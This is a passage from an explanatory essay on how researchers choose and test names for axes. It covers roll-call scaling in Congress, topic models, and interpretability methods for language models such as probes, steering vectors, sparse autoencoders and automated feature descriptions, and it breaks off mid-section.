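Near-right angles are weak evidence here, because this inner product produces them almost everywhere. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) reports that joy was nearly perpendicular to sadness, although opposites should point in opposite directions. Categories made of random objects and word vectors from an untrained model gave the same pattern. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.02 for the 2,048-dimensional model used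 in the paper. Multiplying by the inverse covariance removes the correlations that would otherwise keep word vectors from being nearly perpendicular.

The larger cosines are more informative, but some of them may come from shared words. Even if all word vectors had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, "walks" minus "walk" and "walking" minus "walk" would have a cosine of 0.5, because both differences contain "walk".

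### Probes and steering vectors

Probes and steering vectors are also hard to compare because they change differently when the coordinates change. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every activation. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). A probe with weights (1, 1) has to become (0.5, 1) to keep giving the same scores. The cosine between the probe and the steering vector falls from 1 to 0.8, but their dot product, which is how much steering raises the probe's score, stays at 2. A researcher who wants to know whether a steering vector affects what a probe measures should therefore report the dot product.

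*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) calls adding a probe's weights directly to activations a "type mismatch". It also argues against using one flat geometry everywhere, because the distance between two activation vectors should reflect how much the model's predictions differ. Its alternative is to compute φ, the average of the word vectors γ weighted by the model's probability for each word. The probe's weights are added to φ, and the new average is converted back to the corresponding activation λ. Among all the λ with the chosen probe score, this one changes the predicted probabilities least, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original prediction.

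Inside attention heads, cosines are even harder to interpret. A head compares a "query" vector from one word with "key" vectors from others, using only their dot products, so multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by the inverse of its transpose leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. But it can change the cosine between two keys. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosines with one another. KeyDiff could discard the keys of different words in two networks that compute the same function. This change does not affect the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

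Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular network, so its cosines are facts about that network. But they say that anyone who generalises from such a cosine has to show that it is stable across training runs. The table below adapts their classification. Rotating the activations leaves all six quantities the same, provided that the probes and steering vectors are rotated too.

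| Quantity | After uniform rescaling | After any invertible change |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's score for an input | same | same |
| How much steering raises a probe's score | same | same |
| Number of dimensions a set of directions spans | same | same |
| Cosine between two steering vectors | same | different |
| Order of inputs on the first principal component | same | different |
| Length of a steering vector | different | different |

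### Principal components depend on the prompts

Any two perpendicular directions in a plane describe the same points equally well, so principal components analysis fixes its axes only by ranking directions by variance. Those variances depend on which prompts the researcher collects.

Suppose truth moves the activations by 2 along one coordinate, and switching from English to French moves them by 3 along another. An attribute that is present in a share p of the prompts and moves the activations by g has a variance of p(1 − p)g². If half the prompts are true, truth has a variance of 1. If 10% are in French, language has a variance of 0.81, so the first principal component is truth. If 20% are in French, language has a variance of 1.44 and becomes the first component, although the network has not changed.

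The axes can also lie between the two attributes. If 10% of prompts are again French and half of all prompts are true, but 83% of the French prompts are true, the covariance between the attributes is 0.2. This turns the first component 32 degrees away from truth and towards French. A researcher who looked at the prompts at either end of that component would probably still call it "truth". The closer the two variances are, the smaller the covariance needed to turn the axes by a given angle. If the variances are equal, any nonzero covariance puts the first component at 45 degrees.

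A legislature's agenda affects its main axis in the same way. The same effect may explain why principal components analysis sorted Farquhar and colleagues' film reviews by the last word of the prompt.

### Sparsity as a rule for the axes

Sparse autoencoders are the most ambitious attempt to let the data settle the axes. For an activation vector a, the encoder computes feature activations f, and the decoder uses them to build a reconstruction â:

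f = σ(W_enc·a + b_enc)

â = W_dec·f + b_dec

The function σ keeps the entries of f from being negative, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the original design, training minimises

‖a − â‖² + η·Σ|f_i|,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and η sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. The columns of W_dec have to have length 1, because otherwise the network could shrink the penalty by making f smaller and the columns longer. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of f.

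If training minimized only the reconstruction error, the features would be arbitrary, because replacing W_dec with W_dec·B and f with B⁻¹f gives the same â for any invertible matrix B. Yao and colleagues note that a penalty on each entry of f leaves only the freedom to reorder the features and flip their signs.

Whether the penalty leads to the right features depends on the features. If at most k are active at once and two different sets of feature activations give the same a, their difference is a combination of at most 2k feature directions that adds up to zero. No such combination exists when every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, so each activation vector then has only one sparse description. Features that lie in a small subspace break this condition, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. This argument assumes the directions are known. Learning them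 also requires seeing the features in enough different combinations.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested this with artificial data. They made 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 spread through the whole space and 20 confined to one plane. They then added up eight at a time. Sparse autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature learned in the plane had about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

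Features that occur together cause a different problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one can learn nine, one for each combination, and then needs only one active feature per object instead of two. If "blue" is (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), a blue square is (1, 1). The penalty for describing it with two features is 1 + 1 = 2, while the penalty with a single "blue square" feature of length 1 is about 1.41. So the solution with the lowest loss may not consist of the features that generated the data.

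### Training the same autoencoder twice

If sparsity fixed the axes, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired each feature in one with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

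Autoencoders with 32,768 features, trained on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Using nine seeds on Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. The threshold for a match, a cosine of 0.7, is fairly lenient because it allows two directions to be 45 degrees apart.

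Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict well where the feature would be active. The most similar feature in the other autoencoder had a cosine of 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. Overlap rose with longer training but fell with larger dictionaries, the opposite of what we would expect if larger autoencoders converged on a complete list of features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between autoencoders to the loss function, which has many local minima.

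Leask and colleagues varied the number of features instead. They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and inserted features from larger ones into smaller ones. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller autoencoder lacked, while one that worsened it duplicated something already there. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

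Other features in the larger autoencoders were recombinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large one to test whether they could be broken down further. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, space, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. These parts resembled features in smaller autoencoders. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single autoencoder size gives a unique and complete set of indivisible features, and advise choosing the size to suit the task.

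### Readable features without any learning

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether readable features must come from what a network has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They scored automatic descriptions of the features by how well each description predicted which words would activate its feature.

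In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared, and scores fell to near chance. A random network still gives a word the same vector each time, so a feature for one word can be readable without any learning. In later layers, though, the trained networks' features responded to a wider variety of words, while the random networks' features stayed tied to one or a few.

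### Which features come back

Gerasimov and colleagues give the fullest answer so far to how much an autoencoder's features depend on its random seed. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features of which 64 could be active at once, and recorded how often each feature had a match in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

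The unstable features matter less to the network. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for how rarely the unstable ones are active. They also tend to be more superficial. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable features but only 11.3% of stable ones.

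Stability also distinguishes a trained network from a random one, which readability failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, but the automatic descriptions of features could still score highly.

Individual unstable features rarely reappear in another run, but the subspaces they span in different runs are closely similar. Each run seems to divide roughly the same region along different axes, which makes these features similar to the axes of a voting space. The region's effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space's, so even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance. But the match between runs was nearly as good as the match within a run, which chance can't explain. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

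The type of autoencoder makes a large difference, as these results for GPT-2 show. In each case, about 60 features are active at once.

| Type | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original penalty | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK, which trains for several levels of sparsity at once | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

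The most consistent type gives the worst reconstruction. Longer training doesn't remove the instability. The unstable share for TopK levelled off at around 8% after training on ten billion words and word fragments.

Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off by pooling the features from several runs, dropping near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and briefly training the resulting autoencoder. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, and its features were more stable. However, the method requires training several autoencoders to get one.

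Other researchers have borrowed rules similar to those used in political science. Thomas Fel and colleagues anchor each feature to typical examples computed from the data. Sophie Wang and colleagues put the features in a fixed order and train progressively larger groups, each starting from the first feature, to reconstruct the activations on their own. This resembles the ranking in principal components analysis. Both methods make features more consistent between runs, so results are easier to reproduce. But consistency doesn't show what a feature represents, just as researchers who all fix Edward Kennedy at −1 will get the same scale whatever it measures.

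### Can steering single out a direction?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that observing a steering vector's effect on a model's outputs still doesn't pick out a unique vector. Adding a small vector v to the activations changes the output scores by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of the scores' rates of change with respect to the activations. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then under this approximation, adding any multiple of v₀ to v gives the same effect, so a researcher who sees only the outputs can't tell the resulting vectors apart.

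The algebra is right, but it applies only if such a v₀ exists. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations at each layer and over 100,000 output scores, so J need not have a direction with exactly zero effect. J also varies with the prompt, and v₀ would need to have no effect on the scores for any prompt. The practical claim is therefore that many directions have *almost* no effect, which experiments have to test.

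Venkatesh and Kurapath ran two kinds of experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, using steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. In the first, they added a random vector of length 1 to each steering vector, at right angles to it. Across ten random vectors per trait, the resulting text differed from normally steered text by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. The strength of this evidence depends on the length of the steering vector. If its length is 1, the altered vector has a cosine of 0.71 with it, but if its length is 5, the cosine is 0.98 and the two are practically the same.

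Venkatesh and Kurapath then compared vectors computed from the same prompts in two ways, by subtracting averages and by principal components analysis. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on the text never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. The lowest cosine was for sentiment in Llama, where vectors 123 degrees apart produced similar text. They treat this as their most striking result. But the text would also be similar if neither vector had much effect on sentiment, so the comparison is convincing only where both clearly change the text compared with no steering.

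Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar pattern on a larger set of behaviours. The study computed steering vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat from seven types of prompt on 36 datasets. For the same behaviour, different prompt types gave vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one prompt type also tended to be hard to steer with the others. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* likewise found whole regions of directions that affect refusal.

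Even given these results, some directions in such a set may be better candidates for the label than others. The vectors may share a part that changes the behaviour and differ in parts that reflect the wording of the prompts. If Braun's seven vectors were built like the refusal directions in the earlier example, half shared and half their own, each would have a cosine of 0.71 with the shared part, and the average of all seven would have a cosine of 0.94 with it. A researcher could test this explanation by steering with the average, which should work much less well than the individual vectors if there is no shared part.

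## How can a name given after the fact be tested?

Whatever rule fixes an axis, someone still has to name it. Jackman named his second Senate dimension after the trade votes that loaded on it, and most names in both fields arise in a similar way. A researcher looks at the votes, texts or prompts with the highest scores and names the axis after what they seem to have in common. The name is bound to fit those items, so the researcher has to test it by checking what it implies about votes and texts that nobody has looked at yet.

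### What the top of a list leaves open

Several names usually fit the same list. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, give an example from a topic model, a statistical method for finding words that tend to occur in the same documents. In US senators' Facebook posts, the ten most probable words of one topic were "health, care, access, affordable, services, coverage, healthcare, medicaid, mental, medicare". Coders who also read 50 of the posts called the topic "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights", although "Healthcare" seems the obvious name from the words alone. A finding that women in Congress talk more about healthcare means something different from a finding that they talk more about reproductive rights.

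Published work often gives readers only the list. Of 20 articles that mentioned topic models in three leading political science journals between January 2018 and January 2021, 19 printed the top words for at least some topics, and 11 of those offered no other evidence of what the topics meant. (The researchers may well have read many of the documents, but a reader can't check that.)

A list of top items also doesn't show what a score measures on the rest of the scale. Suppose a score gives each text between 0 and 1 points for how formal the writing is, plus 3 points if it is a legal text. If 2% of texts are legal, everything at the top is legal and a reader will call the score "legal language", even though it measures only formality among the other 98%.

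A name can also become inaccurate over time. Congress has the longest record of this, because researchers have applied the same method to more than two centuries of its votes.

### The many names of NOMINATE's second dimension

According to Voteview, the second dimension has at various times picked up slavery, currency, nativism, civil rights and lifestyle issues. Bateman and Lapinski (2016) explain in *Ideal Points and American Political Development* how Poole and Rosenthal arrive at such names. Poole and Rosenthal compute each roll call's proportional reduction in error, the single-vote version of APRE, first with one dimension and then with two. They note the subjects of the roll calls for which it rises by at least 0.2. They name the dimension after the subject that most often passes this threshold in periods when the second dimension improves the overall fit most.

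The threshold is easier to reach on lopsided votes. If 40 senators voted on the losing side, the second dimension has to remove eight errors, but if only ten did, two are enough.

By this rule, the second dimension was about the currency from 1865 to 1896, when Congress was arguing over whether to coin silver as well as gold. It had no consistent subject from the turn of the century to the 1940s. Civil rights became its subject only after the Second World War, and mainly in the Senate. In the House, civil rights passed the threshold only in the Congress of 1965–67. Anyone who uses second-dimension scores to measure the racial views of House members in the 1950s is therefore relying on a name that the rule doesn't support.

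Even in the Senate, labels other than "race" could fit the second dimension. Poole and Rosenthal described it as separating members by region within each party, and McCarty notes that it may explain regional differences on votes with no explicit connection to race. By the Senate of 1999–2000, civil rights votes had lined up with the first dimension, and Voteview concluded that a second dimension was no longer necessary.

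Renaming a dimension when its content changes is more honest than keeping a name that no longer fits. But if researchers rename it every time, no result can show that the name is wrong, and its fit in each period is no evidence that a single lasting attitude underlies the scores.

### Progressives in the 1920s

The first dimension has kept the same name over time, so the name can turn out to be wrong for a given period. Caughey and Schickler (2016), in *Substance and Change in Congressional Ideology*, tested the label "liberal–conservative" on the 1920s, when party lines did not match the main ideological debate. They hold that an ideology should be a fairly coherent set of general beliefs from which a person could derive positions on particular issues, so it is not enough for positions to go together.

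Progressives in the 1920s wanted higher inheritance taxes, tighter railroad regulation and a constitutional amendment on child labour, and they sat in both parties. *Polarization Lost* (Chatfield, Jenkins and Stewart 2021) describes how differences between the parties in Congress were also narrowing. The 1920s are therefore a good decade for separating "progressive" from "Democrat".

As an outside standard, Caughey and Schickler took 75 roll calls that the Conference for Progressive Political Action, a reform organisation of the time, had used to judge senators. They scaled these votes with an ideal-point model and compared the resulting progressive scores with NOMINATE. NOMINATE's first dimension explained 64% of the variance in the progressive scores, and its two dimensions together explained 76%. The two dimensions explained 69% of the variance among Republicans but only 36% among Democrats.

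John Nance Garner, a future Speaker of the House, shows how the name can mislead. On taxation, he stood well to the right of progressive Democrats and had backed the 1921 plan of Andrew Mellon, the Republican Treasury secretary. Yet DW-NOMINATE put him at the far left of the Democrats, to the left of Adolph Sabath, a well-known Chicago liberal. That position would make sense if the dimension mostly measured how rarely a Democrat voted with the Republicans.

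For about a decade from 1925, the Senate's parties divided along both dimensions. The line between them on a party-line vote ran at 45 degrees to the axes, so the first dimension wasn't a clean measure of party either.

Like the ADA's ratings, the progressive scores come from hand-picked roll calls, so they aren't fully independent of NOMINATE. The low figure for Democrats may also partly reflect a narrower range of progressive scores among them, which would lower the share of variance any measure could explain. Still, the evidence is strong enough that reading a 1920s Democrat's NOMINATE score as a position between progressive and conservative isn't justified without checking the votes behind it.

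### Votes that members never cast

If a score means the same thing in every period, it predicts how members would have voted on bills from before their time. Bateman, Clinton and Lapinski (2017), in *A House Divided?*, checked these predictions for two House votes: an 1877 vote on keeping the army away from polling places, where soldiers had protected Black voters in the South, and a 1922 vote on a bill against lynching. For each vote, they plotted DW-NOMINATE's line between supporters and opponents, along with every member who served between 1877 and 2011.

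Both lines were almost vertical, so the first dimension decided nearly every prediction. John Lewis, a leader of the civil rights movement who later represented Georgia as a Democrat, and Nancy Pelosi both fell on the side that would have removed the soldiers and voted down the anti-lynching bill. The names "Democrat" and "liberal on race" imply opposite votes here. The scores match "Democrat" because Democrats voted that way in 1877 and 1922.

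Bateman and colleagues then fitted a one-dimensional model to civil rights votes alone, so the subject was no longer in doubt. The parties now moved as historians would expect. Republicans started out liberal on civil rights and became more conservative, while Democrats did the reverse. But the typical Republican of 2009 scored about as conservative on race as the typical southern Democrat just after Reconstruction, which is hard to believe.

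Voting rights laws provided a sharper test. Most of those Congress passed between 1957 and 2006 extended protections already in force. If one bill moves policy left from 0 to −1, and the next from −1 to −2, the midpoints between the old and new policies are −0.5 and −1.5. The estimated midpoints should have drifted left over time, but they drifted right, as if the country's policies had been more racially conservative in 2006 than in 1957.

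Growing agreement caused the error. In 2006 the House renewed the Voting Rights Act by 390 votes to 33. A model fitted only to the votes can explain such a majority by putting the midpoint so far right that nearly every member is on its liberal side. The model does not include the other explanation, that the whole debate had moved left.

To add this information, Bateman and colleagues filled in votes that members had not cast. A member who voted for the Voting Rights Act of 1965 would presumably have voted for the much milder act of 1957, and one who opposed the 1957 act would have opposed the 1965 one. Of the 4,166 cases in which a member did vote on several of the linked bills, only 358, or about 9%, went against this reasoning. With the added votes, the party medians spanned −0.5 to 0.75 in 1877 but only −0.5 to 0 in 2009, so the parties were closer together on civil rights in 2009 than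 they had been after Reconstruction.

The added votes contain the historical judgement, so the new scores' agreement with history doesn't independently confirm that judgement. The original scores' wrong predictions are the stronger result because nobody built them in.

Another way to stop content from shifting is to ask the same questions every year. Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder (2022), in *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress*, used a survey of House candidates from 1996 to 2008, analysing the 698 who completed it at least twice. In DW-NOMINATE, about half of the growing distance between the parties comes from sitting members becoming more extreme. In the survey, sitting members barely moved, and nearly all the growth came from new members replacing more moderate ones. Most of the growth was on social issues, with little change on economic ones. The candidates had volunteered and their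 answers were public, so these aren't pure beliefs either. But the answers suggest that calling the first dimension "the role of government in the economy" would miss most of what changed in those years.

### Asking strangers to match labels to texts

This kind of historical knowledge is slow to collect. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart built on 2009 work by Jonathan Chang and colleagues to design cheaper tests, in which crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk answer short multiple-choice questions.

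Some of their tasks check only whether a topic is coherent, so a topic can pass them and still have the wrong name. In one, the worker sees five words, such as "tax, payment, gun, spending, debt", and picks the one that doesn't belong. In another, the worker sees four groups of four words, three from one topic and one from elsewhere, and picks the odd group. For a 100-topic model fitted to senators' Facebook posts, workers picked the odd group nearly 85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

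Two other tasks test the names. In both, a worker reads a randomly chosen post and sees four labels. In the "label intrusion" task, three of the labels belong to the post's three most probable topics, and the worker is asked to pick the one that doesn't fit. In the "optimal label" task, only one label belongs to the post's most probable topic, and the worker is asked to pick the label that fits best.

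All the posts were about domestic policy. The researchers wrote careful labels after reading 50 posts per topic, then compared them with quick labels that assistants had written from word lists. For one topic, the careful label was "Drug Abuse" and the quick one "Prescription Medicine".

| Task and wrong options | Careful labels | Quick labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label intrusion, intruder from domestic policy | 70.3% | 49.0% |
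| Label intrusion, intruder from foreign or military policy | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Optimal label, all wrong labels from domestic policy | 78.8% | 71.7% |
| Optimal label, all wrong labels from foreign or military policy | 96.4% | 91.8% |

The quick labels did as well as the careful ones when the intruder came from a distant subject. The two differed only when the alternatives were closely related. Showing that a label fits better than "Air Force" does very little to settle whether it should be "Drug Abuse" or "Healthcare".

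The tests cost roughly $20 to $60 for 500 questions, but they do not replace checks designed for a particular claim. They show whether a label picks out the right posts. Many later analyses assume that a post with twice the score is twice as much about the subject, which the tests don't check.

### When a language model writes the description

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to name. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI introduced a way to automate the work. They used GPT-4 to describe single neurons, the individual coordinates of a layer, in GPT-2 XL. One model reads passages marked with the neuron's activations and writes a description. Another receives only the description and new passages, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each word. The description's score measures how well these predictions match the real activations. Researchers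 now apply the same procedure to features.

This is a real test because the description has to work on passages that weren't used to write it. But a single score can hide low precision or low recall. Precision is the share of passages fitting the description that activate the feature. Recall is the share of passages activating the feature that fit the description. If a feature is active on all city names, the description "names of French cities" has high precision but low recall.

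In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL by checking whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its description, and only on those. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates. The neurons also had little or no causal effect on how GPT-2 XL used the concepts described.

A description's test score depends as much on the choice of passages as on the description. Suppose a description fits 90% of the passages that activate a feature and 2% of those that don't. In a test with equal numbers of each, its precision is 0.90/0.92, or 98%. If the feature is active on one passage in 1,000 in ordinary text, its precision there is 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.01998), or about 4%. A researcher who guessed that the feature was active wherever the description fit would be wrong about 96% of the time.

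Descriptions of features in Heap and colleagues' random networks could also score well, so a description can be accurate about where a feature is active without giving any information about what the network learned.

The names can also depend on which texts the describer reads. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported what they called an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that most activated a neuron often shared a clear theme in one dataset but a different theme in another. The same happened with directions that combined many neurons. The researchers traced this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of English. A name chosen by reading Wikipedia may describe the most extreme Wikipedia sentences along a direction but be a poor guide to the direction itself.

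Reading a second dataset is one of the easiest checks, and it has prevented at least one false label. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps a lasting record of what a character feels, even when the character is talking about something else. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or simply didn't mention one of 15 emotions. On dialogues held back from training, the probe was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, even the highest-scoring passages had very low scores and little recognisable emotion. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

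### The Assistant Axis

Principal components come without descriptions, so researchers name them largely by looking at the items at each end. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to play 275 characters, from "consultant" to "leviathan", and to answer the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations for each character, ran principal component analysis on the averages, and then identified the characters most and least aligned with each component.

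The first component had bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. Lu and colleagues guessed that it measured how close a character was to the Assistant, the helpful persona that developers train chat models to adopt. The order of characters on this component was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

The later components were harder to name. The second seemed to run from "collective" to "individual" in Qwen and Llama, but from "informal" to "systematic" in Gemma. For the third, they suggested a different name for each model and put a question mark after every one.

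The first component's name passed a test that it could have failed. Lu and colleagues recorded the models answering as themselves and placed the average on each component. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme characters, this average was 0.03 from the end of the first component, but 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine. The components were computed from the characters alone, so the Assistant did not have to fall near the end of the first.

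They then replaced the component with a direction defined by its name, the average for the default Assistant minus the average for the characters. They recommend this version for other models, where the first component may be something else. At the middle layer, the cosine between this direction and the first component was above 0.71, so the two could be up to 45 degrees apart.

In further tests using conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant end during coding help, but their scores fell when simulated users talked about emotional troubles or pressed the models on their own nature. Scores after a first reply also predicted how often the model would go on to answer a harmful question (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). However, "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel" even though the two were about equally far from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues also steered the models along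 the axis.

These results support "Assistant" over a random name, but other names would predict most of them too. The characters at the Assistant end are nearly all careful professionals who write plain prose, as is the default Assistant. "Professional" or "untheatrical" would explain both why those characters are there and why the Assistant is with them. Requests to write in a particular literary voice also lowered the score, as they would if the direction measured style and the model remained the Assistant throughout. When Lu and colleagues ran the same texts through Gemma's base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, the components were almost identical. The base model may have learned about assistants from its training text, but it would also distinguish a bard's prose from a consultant's.

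### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often arrange human emotions along two dimensions, valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (intense or calm). Both names, and people's ratings of emotion words on both scales, existed long before anyone looked inside a language model. This makes the names easier to test than one made up after a direction is found.

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and ran principal components analysis on the results. The first component, which ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, explained 26% of the variance, and the second explained 15%. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of human ratings, the first component correlated with rated valence at 0.81 and the second with rated arousal at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find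 this surprising, and expect a much simpler model of word meanings might show the same structure.

The label "valence" has held up well in other models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with stories written by each. At the best layer, the first component's correlation with valence was between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations of model and story set.

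Support for the label "arousal" depended on which model had written the stories. The second component's correlation with arousal reached 0.45 in one model and 0.41 in the other with Gemma's stories, but 0.17 and 0.21 with Apertus's. Each figure is the best from 31 or 40 layers, so the lower two are close to what chance would produce. For 171 words, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the best of 40 unrelated layers would reach nearly 0.2.

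*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) suggests why the second name is weaker. The first principal component alone correlated with valence at up to 0.89, while information about arousal was spread over several later components. A weighted combination of components reached a correlation of 0.87 with arousal, as measured by the model's own ratings of the emotion words.

Models that process images as well as text show the same difference. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) examined 21 combinations of model and source material, with six emotions in each. In 14 of them, the first component correlated above 0.8 with at least one set of human valence ratings. The second component correlated that strongly with arousal in only four. With only six emotions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant, so the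 count across combinations is more informative than any single correlation.

Even a name that passes these tests may apply only in some layers. With Apertus's stories, the first component in Gemma-4-E4B was strongly related to valence in earlier layers and almost unrelated to it by layer 18. The emotions kept nearly the same arrangement relative to one another, so the information about valence was probably still there. Some other difference between the stories may have accounted for more of the variance than valence did by that layer.

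### Setting rival names against each other

A test of a name should start with its strongest competitors. The researcher writes down every name that fits the top of the list, including dull ones such as topic, length and style, and works out where their predictions differ. For the Assistant Axis, three names might give these predictions:

| New text | "Assistant" | "Professional" | "Plain style" |
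|---|---|---|---|
| The Assistant explains some code | high | high | high |
| A human accountant plainly describes a day at work | low | high | high |
| A human surgeon explains an operation in verse | low | high | low |
| A human teenager plainly describes lunch | low | low | high |
| The Assistant, as itself, tells a silly joke in rhyme | high | low | low |

Only the other four texts can separate the names, since all three names predict a high score for the first. Sofroniew and colleagues ran a similar test by changing only the number in a user's message about taking a painkiller. A direction that responded only to the words "pain" and "Tylenol" would give about the same score for a safe dose and a dangerous one, but in later layers the score for "terrified" rose with the dangerous dose.

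The new texts should come from a source that wasn't used to choose the name, and their scores should cover the whole range, including the middle. Researchers should fix their predictions before anyone sees the scores. Anyone who judges which texts count as "professional" shouldn't see the scores either, because it is easy to find something professional about a text they know scored high.

Two names can be compared by counting how often the direction agrees with each on pairs of texts for which they predict opposite orders. With 40 such pairs, a direction unrelated to either name would agree with a given one on 30 or more about once in 900 tries. This calculation treats the pairs as independent, so it doesn't apply to 40 rewrites of one template. If the direction agrees with "Professional" on 30 of the 40 pairs, the other ten are worth reading because they may share something that suggests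 a better name. That name then needs to be tested on new pairs.

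## Does steering a model along a direction prove the label?

Interpretability researchers can move a language model along a direction and run it again, an experiment that isn't possible with a senator. To steer the model, they replace its activations a with a + sv as it runs, where v is the direction and s sets the strength. They can also remove the direction by subtracting the part of a that lies along it, which turns a into a − (a·v)v if v has length 1.

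If either change alters what the model does, the direction influences the behaviour. But several names for the direction may predict the same change.

### A direction that is half "Republican"

Suppose a network represents how conservative a text is as c and how Republican it is as r. A judge rates the slant of the model's essays, and the rating goes up with c + r. A second outcome is the model's support for a tax rise that a Republican president has proposed. Party loyalty raises that support and conservatism lowers it, so it changes with r − c. Steering with strength 2 then has these effects:

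| Direction (c, r) | Slant rating | Support for the tax rise |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative (1, 0) | +2 | −2 |
| Republican (0, 1) | +2 | +2 |
| Half of each (0.5, 0.5) | +2 | 0 |

The slant rating rises by the same amount in every row, so it gives no reason to prefer one label to another. Kim and colleagues' essay ratings have this weakness.

Removing a direction has the same problem. A text with c = 2 and r = 0 has a rating of 2. Removing the mixed direction subtracts 1 from each coordinate, which leaves c = 1 and r = −1 and lowers the rating to 0. Removing a purely conservative direction would also lower the rating to 0, but here half of the fall comes from the drop in r, which moves the text towards the Democrats.

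### Steering along a DW-NOMINATE direction

*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) used Kim and colleagues' method to steer three open models along directions fitted to DW-NOMINATE scores, and measured new behaviours.

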